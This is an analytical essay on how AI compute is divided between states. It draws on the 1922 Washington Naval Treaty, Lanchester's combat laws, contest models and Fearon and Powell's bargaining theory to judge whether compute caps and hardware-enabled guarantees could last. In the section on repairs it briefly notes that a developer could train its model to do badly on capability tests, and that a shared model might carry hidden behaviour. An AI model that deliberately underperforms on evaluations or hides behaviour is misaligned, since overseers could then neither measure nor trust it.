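The United States and China together have about 82% of the AI compute acquired since 2022. Some of the remaining 18% belongs to American cloud companies. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had powerful scientific computers, had only marginal shares of AI clusters in 2025. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford research that found data centres suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

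Even 1% of the world's compute is a lot of chips, about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. DeepSeek became one of China's leading developers with about 1% of a much smaller total, though it could hire from a very large pool of Chinese engineers. A state with 1% could also skip training and use all its chips to run open models, which would put it months rather than years behind the frontier. It would then depend on Chinese or American developers to keep releasing good models for free.

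Some small states have more power over the supply of compute than over its use. The Netherlands has ASML, and nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors as the United States, so a crisis in Taiwan could change the ratio of US to Chinese compute without either country building a data centre. A state that stopped supplies could do great damage, but it would also damage its own economy, so the threat is more believable as a last resort than in an ordinary dispute.

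*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and examines the positions of 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies have nine of these positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips. Switzerland might be able to influence its companies' decisions abroad, while Vietnam can tax or regulate what happens in its factories. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection proves that a government has control.

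A country that hosts data centres may have little control over them. Malaysia has large data centres full of Nvidia chips, but American rules determine which new chips it can get and whether Chinese companies can rent many of them. Liu and Turobov also find that governments often overlook what they have. National AI strategies tend to mention language models and investment but leave out the materials, packaging and networking equipment on which a small country's bargaining position may depend.

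### When AI does most of the research

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, at the centre of the American debate over chip controls. The record since 2022 is a poor guide to a period when AI systems do the research, because people did it for most of those years, and good engineers could partly make up for a Chinese laboratory's lack of chips.

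The data are also too few to estimate an elasticity. They cover one pair of countries whose compute ratio has probably stayed between about 5 and 10 to 1, and methods flowed between them the whole time. A lag of six to nine months could mean that compute matters little, or that it matters a lot and Chinese developers have been good at copying. The data can't settle which is true because copying was easy throughout the period.

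Chinese developers may find it harder to copy American models even if export controls don't change, because they can distill a model only if they can use it. A laboratory may decide not to sell access to its best model if the model is more valuable for research than as a product. Outsiders then couldn't train on its answers or include it in a comparison. Lennart Heim, who studies compute policy, told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." Chinese models could stay nine months behind the American models available to the public while falling further behind those that laboratories keep for their own research.

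## The naval ratios of 1922 and the mathematics of contests

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-documented case of a state accepting a fixed minority share of something it considered vital. The United States and China have never agreed on how much compute each may hold, so their history offers no example. Under the treaty, five countries limited their battleship tonnage by ratio, and Japan accepted three tons for every five allowed to the United States. Many Japanese admirals spent the next twelve years trying to undo that ratio.

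### Five, five and three

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building large battleships at great expense. On 12 November the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a plan to end this construction. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he specified which ships should be scrapped. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* reports that he also proposed a ten-year ban on building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, which carried the heaviest guns) and a ratio of 10:10:6 for the three countries' total capital-ship tonnage. His figures became the reference point for the rest of the talks.

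The treaty kept this ratio. Its text, in the British foreign ministry's archive, FCDO (1924), allows the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also limits new capital ships to 35,000 tons each. The negotiators limited both the total and the size of each unit, much as Moolenaar wants to do with China's AI chips.

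Hughes's ratio roughly matched the ships that the three largest navies already had. Japan's delegation replied that the country's geographical position justified slightly more than 60%. Hughes instructed the US ambassador in Tokyo by telegram to do his utmost to talk the Japanese government out of insisting on a change.

### Why Japan wanted 70%

The historian Sadao Asada used the Japanese navy's records for a chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). He traces the demand for 70% to a rule of thumb that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43% stronger if Japan had 7 ships to America's 10, slightly below that threshold, but 67% stronger if Japan had 6.

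American officers used a different rule and got nearly the same answer. Zimm explains in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* that they expected a fleet to lose 10% of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it sailed from its main base. After 3,000 miles, a fleet of 10 would fight like a fleet of 7. It would equal a Japanese fleet of 7 and be only 17% stronger than a fleet of 6, a margin that American planners thought barely adequate.

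No ratio could therefore make both navies feel safe. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, remarked that the two navies' studies of strategy agreed exactly, and that this was why one side insisted on 60% and the other on 70%.

The calculations were less exact than the admirals' confidence suggested. The American rule did not specify whether each 10% came off the original strength or what remained. If it came off what remained, a fleet of 10 would arrive with a strength of 7.3 and have a slight advantage over a fleet of 7.

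### Bases in exchange for ships

Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led the delegation and overruled Kato Kanji. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how he broke the deadlock by accepting 60% in return for a US agreement not to strengthen its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam.

By the American navy's own rule, Japan was better off with the smaller share and no American bases nearby than it would have been with the larger share and the bases. From a strong base in the Philippines, an American fleet of 10 could have fought at close to full strength, so a Japanese fleet of 7 would have had 70% of its opponent's power. Without the base, the American fleet would have had the effective strength of 7, so a Japanese fleet of 6 would have had 86%.

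Kato Tomosaburo also doubted that Japan could keep even 60% without a treaty. He had told the Japanese parliament in 1919 that his country could not manage a building race with the United States. Later events bear him out, and the treaty had given Japan a larger share than it could have built without one. In December 1941, by Zimm's count, the United States had 82 surface warships under construction and Japan had 21, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1.

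Kato Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He thought Japan needed a larger share in peacetime because the United States could turn its industry into warships once a war began. He also considered the ratio unfair, because he believed a sovereign country had a right to equality. Asada reports that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji shouted with tears in his eyes that for him war with America had begun.

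### Competition in other ships

The treaty set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and competition moved there. Japan built large, fast submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific, so that the battleships would meet on better terms. The foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection recalls a warning that the political scientist Hedley Bull drew from this period for American and Soviet negotiators. Limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on submarines and aircraft carriers, and limits on long-range nuclear missiles alone might similarly push effort into other weapons. (The treaty did cap carriers, but at a level that left room to build them.)

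A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits to the smaller ships. Japanese and British delegates worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 65% in cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, or 68.7% overall. The navy ministry in Tokyo rejected it for falling short of 70%. The conference then failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers.

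By this time the 70% figure was accepted on faith. In February 1930, Kato Kanji was still telling reporters that 70% could not threaten anyone because the navy had calculated it for a strictly defensive strategy, according to *Japan's Main Claim*, a newspaper report of the time on Papers Past. Soon afterwards, a further treaty in London extended the limits to the smaller ships.

In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave both treaties when they expired in 1936. Zimm gives two military reasons. In war games, Japanese officers had never found the American fleet early enough to wear it down as planned, so a 60% ratio still looked too small. Japan's new ships were also heavier than it had declared. The carriers *Hiryu* and *Soryu*, officially 10,500 tons each, were over 18,000.

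Meanwhile the United States had not built all the cruisers and destroyers it was allowed. By 1936 the American and Japanese fleets were close to 10 to 7 in overall tonnage, the ratio Japan had wanted since before the treaty. But in 1940 Congress authorised a doubling of the American fleet, and Japan's leaders could see that their position would only get worse. This is an example of what bargaining theorists call a commitment problem.

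### Lanchester's laws

Both navies relied on rules of thumb, but a mathematical theory of such battles already existed. The British engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, set out what he called the N-square law, and a Russian, M. Osipov, published similar equations at about the same time. Suppose that fleets of *A* and *B* ships fire at each other, and that each ship destroys enemy ships at a constant rate, α for the first fleet and β for the second:

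dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Multiplying the first equation by αA and the second by βB makes their right-hand sides equal, so αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle. If the ships are equally good, a winner that starts with A ships against B has √(A² − B²) left when the loser has none. Fleet size is squared because a larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's shells over more ships.

Under the linear law, which describes other kinds of fighting, the winner has only A − B left.

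| Starting fleets | Winner's ships left, square law | Winner's ships left, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 7 | 7.1 | 3 |
| 10 against 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 against 6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 9 against 1 | 8.9 | 8 |

Under the square law, a fleet of 7 ships fighting 10 American ships is destroyed after sinking fewer than three of them. For the two fleets to be equal, each of the 7 ships would have to be about twice as effective as an American ship. In a fleet of 6, each would have to be 2.8 times as effective. This helps to explain why the Japanese navy put so much effort into better ships and exhausting night drills, and why these efforts were unlikely to be enough.

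Under the law, a side also gains by concentrating its ships. A fleet of 10 that meets two separate fleets of 7, one after the other, can destroy both and have 1.4 ships left. If the two fleets of 7 join first, they destroy the fleet of 10 and have 9.8 ships left. A country's share of all ships can therefore differ greatly from its share in a battle. The United States had 17 battleships in December 1941, but only eight were at Pearl Harbor.

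Zimm reconstructs how the US Naval War College compared the two battle lines. The American ships had 160 heavy guns to Japan's 96 and could absorb about 1.7 times as many hits. Multiplying the two advantages gives 2.8, as the square law predicts for 10 against 6. When he adds the effects of armour and range, the American fleet does about four times as much proportional damage as it suffers at medium range and twice as much at long range. He squares the fourfold figure to conclude that American losses would be a sixteenth of Japan's, but that figure already includes the square-law effect. By Lanchester's equations, an American line with a fourfold advantage would lose about 13% of its strength in destroying the Japanese one.

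The square law holds when every ship or soldier can aim at any enemy and switch targets after destroying one, and does damage gradually. The linear law holds when fighters can only fight one on one, as with spears in a narrow pass. It also holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a larger force then offers more targets. Some analysts of modern war use an exponent of 1.5 as a compromise.

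Real battles often fit neither law. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law on data from several air campaigns and found that air combat did not obey it. Instead, they found a consistent difference between attacking and defending. The general who wrote the preface to Lanchester's book admired the law but warned that war has too many conflicting factors and too much chance for exact science to govern it.

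Under the square law, fighting strength has an elasticity of 2 with respect to numbers. If two sides could each direct drones in proportion to their compute, and the drones fought under the square law, the side with 10% of the compute would have about 1.2% of the combined fighting strength. In practice, factory capacity would probably limit the number of drones before chips did. Cyberattacks fit the law even less well, because one flaw can give access to thousands of computers and a second copy of the same attack adds nothing.

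### How decisive a contest is

Lanchester's equations always give the same winner, whereas real contests are uncertain. Economists represent this uncertainty with a contest success function. If one side puts in *x* and the other *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

x^*m* / (x^*m* + y^*m*)

The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss, whatever each side puts in. At *m* = 1 the contest works like a lottery in which each unit of resources is one ticket. As *m* rises further, the side with more resources becomes almost certain to win.

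| Exponent *m* | Smaller side's chance, 10 against 90 | 6 against 10 | 7 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 44% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 26% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 7% | 14% |

A 10% share of compute means a 10% chance of winning only if *m* is 1. If *m* is 5, the chance is about 1 in 59,000.

The formula can also be applied to the dispute over 60% and 70%. The Japanese rule implies that a defending ship is worth 1.5 attacking ships, so Japan's 7 would count as 10.5 against the attacker's 10, and its 6 would count as 9. At *m* = 1, Japan's chance of winning would be 51% with the larger fleet and 47% with the smaller. At *m* = 20, the chances would be 73% and 11%. Asada reports that Japanese officers saw the gap between the two ratios as the difference between victory and defeat, which would be true only if *m* were very high. Weather, luck and poor information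 all lower *m*, so the ten-point difference probably mattered much less than either navy believed.

A small holder can do better if there are many separate contests. Suppose a holder with 90 units spreads them evenly over ten contests, and a holder with 10 units puts them all into one. The smaller holder then has 10 units against 9 in that contest, and even at *m* = 20 it has an 89% chance of winning. This works only if the larger holder doesn't notice in time to move a few units there. A country with little compute might similarly become very good at one application, such as drug discovery, while giving up the others.

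In this formula a fixed ratio gives the same odds however large both sides become. Another version uses the difference between the two sides, so growth at a fixed ratio favours the larger one. If a gap of 90 units gave the smaller side odds of 1 to 9, a gap of 900 would give it odds of about 1 to 3.5 billion. Moolenaar's wish for an ever-widening gap in compute makes more sense if contests between AI systems follow this second version.

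*m* is hard to estimate for AI. In May 2023, voters on Arena would have preferred the best American model to the best Chinese one about 85% of the time. If the compute ratio was 7.2 to 1, this implies an *m* of about 0.9. By March 2026 the two were nearly level, which implies an *m* close to zero. But Chinese developers had learned from American models in the meantime, and a vote for the better answer is not a contest in which each side tries to defeat the other.

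### Deterrence with a small force

The Japanese navy wanted its fleet to deter the United States by making an attack likely to fail. This kind of deterrence requires nearly equal forces, at least at the place of battle. A state can also deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which requires only enough weapons that those surviving the attack could do unacceptable damage.

A state with 100 nuclear warheads can expect to land 10 on a rival with thousands if 20% of its warheads would survive a first strike and half of those would get through the rival's defences. The rival gains little by doubling its own arsenal if the surviving warheads are on submarines that it can't find. Beyond a certain point, the ratio between the two forces hardly matters, and the elasticity of strategic power with respect to numbers is close to zero.

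The result is very sensitive to the survival rate. If better sensors and AI cut that rate from 20% to 1%, the state could expect to land only half a warhead on average. If each warhead's survival is independent of the others, the chance that at least one would get through falls from almost 100% to about 39%. A cautious government would probably still not risk a city at those odds, but it might in a crisis if it expected to be attacked anyway.

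A small stock of compute is not a force of this kind. Data centres are large, fixed and dependent on the power grid, so an attacker can find them far more easily than a submarine. A state with some other means of retaliation can tolerate a small share of compute because it can still deter attack. It needs enough compute to protect its weapons and the networks that control them, and that amount depends on what its rival can do to them rather than on any fixed percentage.

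### From battleships to chips

Battleships were much easier to count than chips. The two treaty battle lines had 25 ships between them, and American analysts could estimate most of a Japanese ship's features from photographs. But they sometimes misjudged its armour by three inches, and Allied intelligence badly underestimated the giant battleship *Yamato*. With compute, even the count is uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom.

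Battleships also took years to build, so a navy had time to respond if another broke the treaty. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would grow ninefold over a two-year notice period, and a state that prepared in secret could be far ahead before the notice ran out.

The most important difference between AI and battleships is that AI can help design better AI. A fixed ratio of tonnage kept the balance of fighting power roughly fixed, apart from the effects of training and modernisation. But if AI systems do most AI research, two sides could keep exactly to a fixed ratio of compute while the gap between their capabilities kept growing.

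Distance helped Japan in a way that it would not help a small holder of compute. An American fleet lost almost a third of its strength by crossing the Pacific, and Kato Tomosaburo could tolerate a ratio of 10 to 6 partly because the crossing reduced it to 7 to 6. An AI system can attack a computer network on another continent about as easily as one next door.

Two features of the naval treaty carry over well to AI. Japan accepted a smaller share because it valued a concession about bases more than the extra ships. A state with few chips might likewise accept its share in return for secure supplies or limits on how the leader uses its chips. The signatories also shifted their competition to the types of ships the treaty did not limit. If an agreement limited training runs, developers would have more reason to work on inference, better methods and data.

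The shares now under discussion are also much less equal than Japan's. The 1922 ratio gave Japan 60% of the American total and caused lasting resentment, whereas Moolenaar would allow China 10%.

### Whether AI can be counted and capped

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider the whole comparison with weapons mistaken. The same model can help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist on a single day, and an inspector would see no change in what its owner has. Countries compete over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, and in their view inspections and ceilings can't work for any of these. They also expect China to cheat on a treaty that the United States would obey, as Germany cheated on the Treaty of Versailles. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the passage on why AI doesn't fit arms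 control.)

To enforce a limit on AI compute, inspectors would count chips rather than uses of AI, which nobody can count. The Washington treaty didn't control what navies did with their battleships either. A limit on chips also limits chip-hours, since a holder of a million H100s can't use more than about 8.8 billion chip-hours in a year. Scher and colleagues' plan to keep all but the smallest clusters in monitored facilities depends on this kind of count. The count would not include model weights or better methods, so the same million chips could do more every year.

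Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the inputs. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools. That policy also requires officials to know where chips go. They admit that some chips get past the controls, and mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Their argument is stronger against a treaty than against counting chips. The United States can restrict its own exports without China's consent, but inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to verify a cap on Huawei's output.

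Battleships had no civilian purpose, so the 1922 treaty saved each government money. But a state that gives up AI chips also gives up software, scientific research and medical advances, so it has more reason to cheat.

Japan cheated by declaring the *Hiryu* and the *Soryu* at little more than half their true weight, which a count of its ships would not have revealed. Inspectors of a compute agreement would likewise have to test what the chips can do as well as count them.

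## Bargaining theory and whether an agreed division can last

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. Japan and the United States, for example, both lost a great deal in a war that some settlement could have prevented. Fearon's answer and two later models that build on it give conditions under which an agreed division of compute could last.

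### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 10% of the value. Fighting is then worth 54 units to the stronger state (60% of the remaining 90) and 36 to the weaker. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 54 and 64 units.

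The two states may still fight because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to mislead. If both states in the example thought they had a 60% chance of winning, each would demand at least 54 units, and no division could satisfy both. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence about its opponent, but couldn't use this to get a better offer. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

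An exact count of chips would settle only part of such a disagreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but would find it much harder to learn which algorithms it runs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a covert cyberattack could leave a state weaker than it knows, so it might enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided.

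Fearon's other explanation applies even when both sides know everything. No authority above states enforces their agreements, so each must consider whether the other will still want to keep the deal later. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use this strength against Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise. A declining state in this position fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

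### A 60 to 40 split that drifts

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to a large and rapid shift in power. Let *p* be the rising side's chance of winning a war now, Δ the amount by which this chance is about to increase, and *d* the fraction of the total that a war would destroy. By fighting now, the declining side can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising side will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting and won't accept less, so the declining side can expect at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side does better to fight now when

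Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is the shift in power, measured by what the rising party could gain in a war, and the right side is what the two parties save by not fighting.

Suppose two countries agree on a 60 to 40 split, and superexponential growth then shifts it to 86 to 14, as in Davidson's growth model. If each side's share equals its chance of winning, Δ is 0.26.

| Fraction that war destroys | Smaller side's expected result if it fights now | Most it can expect if it waits |
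|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 23 |
| 20% | 32 | 31 |
| 30% | 28 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 57 |

The smaller side gains by fighting early if war would destroy less than about 21% of the total. Even this threshold rests on an assumption that favours peace, because the last column assumes that the larger side will later hand over everything it couldn't win by force. If the larger side instead keeps what peace saves, the smaller side can expect only what it could then win in a war, which is 14% of whatever the war leaves, compared with 40% today. A patient state would therefore fight now, however destructive the war.

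The larger side also has a reason to abandon the deal. If war destroys 10%, then once its chance of winning passes two thirds, it can get more than its agreed 60 by fighting, and at 86 to 14 it can get 77. It probably won't need to fight, since the smaller side will give way to the threat. The LessWrong post makes the same point about a country with a decisive strategic advantage: other countries can no longer punish it for breaking its word. The smaller side acts early because it can foresee that the larger side will later have no reason to keep the agreement, even if the original division was fair.

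A full nuclear war would destroy far more than 21% of what the two sides have. But a state that fears falling behind might sabotage its rival's data centres and expect the fighting to stop there, in which case the relevant *d* is small. Experts disagree widely about how likely such action is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence, because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a large shift in compute would change the odds of a war very little, but states might still act on a mistaken fear of a first strike.

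A country with a very small share has less reason to fight early than one with a middling share. In the same growth model, a country that starts with 10% falls to about 1.2%, so Δ is only 0.088. It gains by fighting now only if war would destroy less than about 8% of the total.

### Slow changes and sudden jumps

The calculation above assumes that power shifts all at once. A slower shift gives the smaller side some years of benefits first, which helps keep the peace if that side values the present more than the future. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year and war would destroy 10%, peace is possible by the same reasoning when the shift from 60 to 86 takes about four years or longer. But at four years, the larger side would have to give the smaller one practically all the benefits during the shift, which an agreement on compute would rarely do.

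A division of compute can also shift power by itself, because chips are both what the states bargain over and a source of bargaining power. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this problem for territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning that war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round.

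One might expect the weaker state to refuse every concession, since each makes the next demand harder to resist. Yet if a small transfer always changes the odds by a small amount, the states in the model never fight. The state that makes the proposals asks for so little each time that resistance isn't worth a war. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share, the demand in each round is

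c × (1 − δ)²

Here *c* is the other state's cost of war, and δ is the value of a benefit one round from now compared with the same benefit today. If a war costs as much as one round's total benefits and δ is 0.9, the demand is 1% of the territory. A state that starts with 40% would lose it all in about 40 rounds, without a war. A compute agreement could erode in the same way, with a slightly higher cap one year and an overlooked data centre the next.

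Whether the weaker state keeps anything in the long run depends on returns to scale. Fearon uses a contest success function like the one applied to the 1922 navies, with exponent *a*. If *a* is below 1, extra resources add little to a state's chances, and almost any starting division moves towards rough equality. If *a* is above 1, the larger state tends to absorb the smaller one gradually. The exponent corresponds to the elasticity for compute, so the increasing returns that make a small share of compute produce little would also make that share hard to keep.

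The larger side still needs a believable threat to demand more. This table uses *a* = 2 and a war that destroys 10% of the total.

| Larger side's share | Its chance of winning | Its expected result from fighting | Does it gain by fighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 54 | No |
| 60% | 69% | 62 | Yes |
| 75% | 90% | 81 | Yes |
| 90% | 99% | 89 | No |

A side with 90% has so little left to win that even a nearly certain victory isn't worth the damage. Fearon reaches a similar result for resources that states can't divide finely. In his model, roughly equal and very unequal divisions are peaceful, but moderately unequal ones lead to war if the states are patient enough. A cap that leaves China with a tenth of the American total may therefore be less likely to cause a war than a ratio of 3 to 1, even if it is unfair.

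War also becomes possible if a small transfer greatly changes each side's odds of winning. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A small transfer of chips could have this effect if it took one side past a capability threshold, for example by making its cluster just large enough to find the other's submarines. Powell shows that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of everything, the jump in the probability of winning must exceed d/(1 − d). That is 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% and 43 points if it destroys 30%.

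States can divide chips much more finely than islands, which should make bargaining easier. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away part of its new strength if this removes its rival's reason to attack. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. Similarly, a country whose compute was growing fast enough to worry a rival could sell that rival chips.

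### When a majority can exclude the rest

When more than two parties hold shares, some can combine against the others. In his post for Forethought, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the world's output. If larger blocs grow faster, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two were left.

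People who foresee this may refuse to take part. Suppose everyone cares most about not being excluded. Two equal holders are safe from each other, since neither has a majority. Among three, two can exclude the third and then stop. Among four, it takes three to exclude anyone, and whichever of the three expected to be excluded next would refuse, so a group of four is safe. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe too. Even with foresight, then, 64 of the original 100 could exclude the other 36, but the exclusions would stop there.

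Davidson gives several reasons a bloc might hold together even without such reasoning. Its members might share an ideology such as democracy, or AI might let them make binding commitments. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop one half of the economy from breaking away. Some members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.

A small holder can have great bargaining power for a while. If three holders have 45%, 45% and 10% of the compute, any two of them form a majority, so each large holder needs the small one to outweigh the other. But once the small holder has helped one large holder outgrow the other, that partner has 82% of the compute the two allies hold together and no longer needs help. The small holder should therefore ask for compensation in advance, in a form its partner can't take back.

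### Repairs and the problems they bring

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine ways to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power. Several would rely on a device that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A tamper-proof case would hold an AI chip and a second processor that monitors all data going in and out of the chip. This processor could prove to outsiders that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block forbidden calculations. Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret key that the chip uses to sign its claims. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

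| Repair | What it counters | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal caps on training compute | The larger holder's better models | Spare chips can run AI researchers instead |
| Equal caps on research compute | The larger holder's faster research | Inspectors must tell research from ordinary use |
| Limits on growth in total compute | Output that pays for more chips | Better methods still make the same chips more powerful |
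| Shared access to one model | Differences in model quality | The developer may hold back its best model |
| Mutual vetoes built into chips | The larger holder's freedom to ignore the deal | Either side can switch the other off |
| A joint project | Racing between separate projects | Members compete to control the project |
| Limits on physical build-up | The use of AI to build larger armed forces | Cyberattacks and propaganda need few new machines |

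In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, equal caps on training would make output proportional to inference compute. Aarne and Petrie warn that the side with more chips could still use them to discover better algorithms, which would give it better AI researchers. A cap on research compute addresses this only if both sides get the same absolute amount. Under a percentage limit like Larsen and Dean's, a side with 90% of the compute could still use nine times as much for research as a side with 10%.

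A research cap would also be hard to verify, because a chip running an AI that does research performs much the same calculations as a chip running one that answers customers. Aarne and Petrie discuss restricting some chips to uses other than research, but they expect the rules to be very difficult to write. Total compute is easier to limit, since officials could track chips through the supply chain without any new device. A cap on measured capability would also cover gains from better methods, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

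If the leader shares its model, the follower's output becomes proportional to its compute again, without limits on anyone's chips. The proposed device would let the leader send an encrypted copy that ran privately on the follower's chips and that the leader couldn't withdraw. The follower couldn't modify or inspect the copy, so it would have to trust that the copy contained no hidden behaviour. Aarne and Petrie think chips could not easily enforce a duty to share future models. That duty would probably depend on ordinary diplomacy, perhaps with the follower paying a market price, and the leader would be most tempted to break it when it had made its most important advance.

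A mutual veto gives the smaller side more leverage than its share of the chips alone would. In the simplest version, each bloc's chips would need regular licences from the other bloc to keep running. Aarne and Petrie expect a state that is behind to use the threat of refusing licences to negotiate for a slower pace or for access to technology, but they don't expect states to refuse them often.

A veto is dangerous because it rewards whoever acts first. Suppose that switching off its rival's chips at the start of a war would raise a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and that having its own chips switched off would lower it by 10. By Powell's version of Fearon's condition for surprise attacks, no division would then be safe if war destroyed less than about 17% of the total. The advantage of acting first would be smaller if chips could still run a set of approved everyday uses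 after their licence expired. If three blocs held vetoes and it took two of them to renew the licences, any two could also refuse until the third met their demands.

A joint project removes the reason to race, provided nobody runs a secret project outside it. The devices could help verify that nobody does. The dispute is then over control of the joint project. Voting rules can leave one member in charge, as MacAskill's draft treaty shows. A member that hosts the data centres might also seize them.

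States could instead let AI capabilities diverge and agree not to build much larger armed forces, for example by limiting their drone fleets. Inspectors don't need special chips to count drones, although a state might convert a large civilian fleet to military use. The limit would also do little to stop a state from gaining an advantage through better strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion. If one state's economy became many times larger than the other's, that state could rearm much faster after breaking the agreement.

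All these measures require the leader to give up a large advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer what they call a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader keeps its lead but promises not to use AI to threaten other states' security. It might promise not to build missile defences that would make their nuclear weapons ineffective. But such a promise can cover only the dangerous technologies that people can foresee. By the time somebody invented a new one, the follower would be too far behind to bargain effectively. The follower therefore has reason to insist on a balance of power early, while its military and economic strength still gives it bargaining power.

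Patell and Guest study how the United States could make a promise of this kind believable. A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. They think it is very hard to reassure a rival that is certain of American dominance, but easier if the rival has realistic doubts. The rival may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use that advantage to destroy other states. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it came true, it would see a 12.5% risk that all three would happen. A promise that halved only the last probability would halve the total risk, which might be enough to prevent an attack.

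### Whether states would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie also model two states that already have an agreement and must decide whether to break it secretly. They give cooperation a value of 1 and give both a lost race and a catastrophe a value of 0. A state keeps the agreement if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race. P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins.

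Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. A state would then break the agreement only if it thought this gave it a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to 56%. Fast detection helps because the other side can respond at once, which keeps the cheat's chance close to 50%. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), or one third when winning is worth 1.5, cheating doesn't pay even for a state that is sure to win. (The paper misprints this threshold as 1/U(W).)

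Aarne and Petrie therefore think that agreements based on verification may be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips themselves. If a state found a way around the enforcement, it could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Under verification alone, everyone could abandon the rules at once. But both sides would then have large stocks of unrestricted chips, so a breakdown could start an extremely fast race.

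The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing the race were worth 0.3, the 74% would fall to 68%, so this assumption doesn't change the result much.

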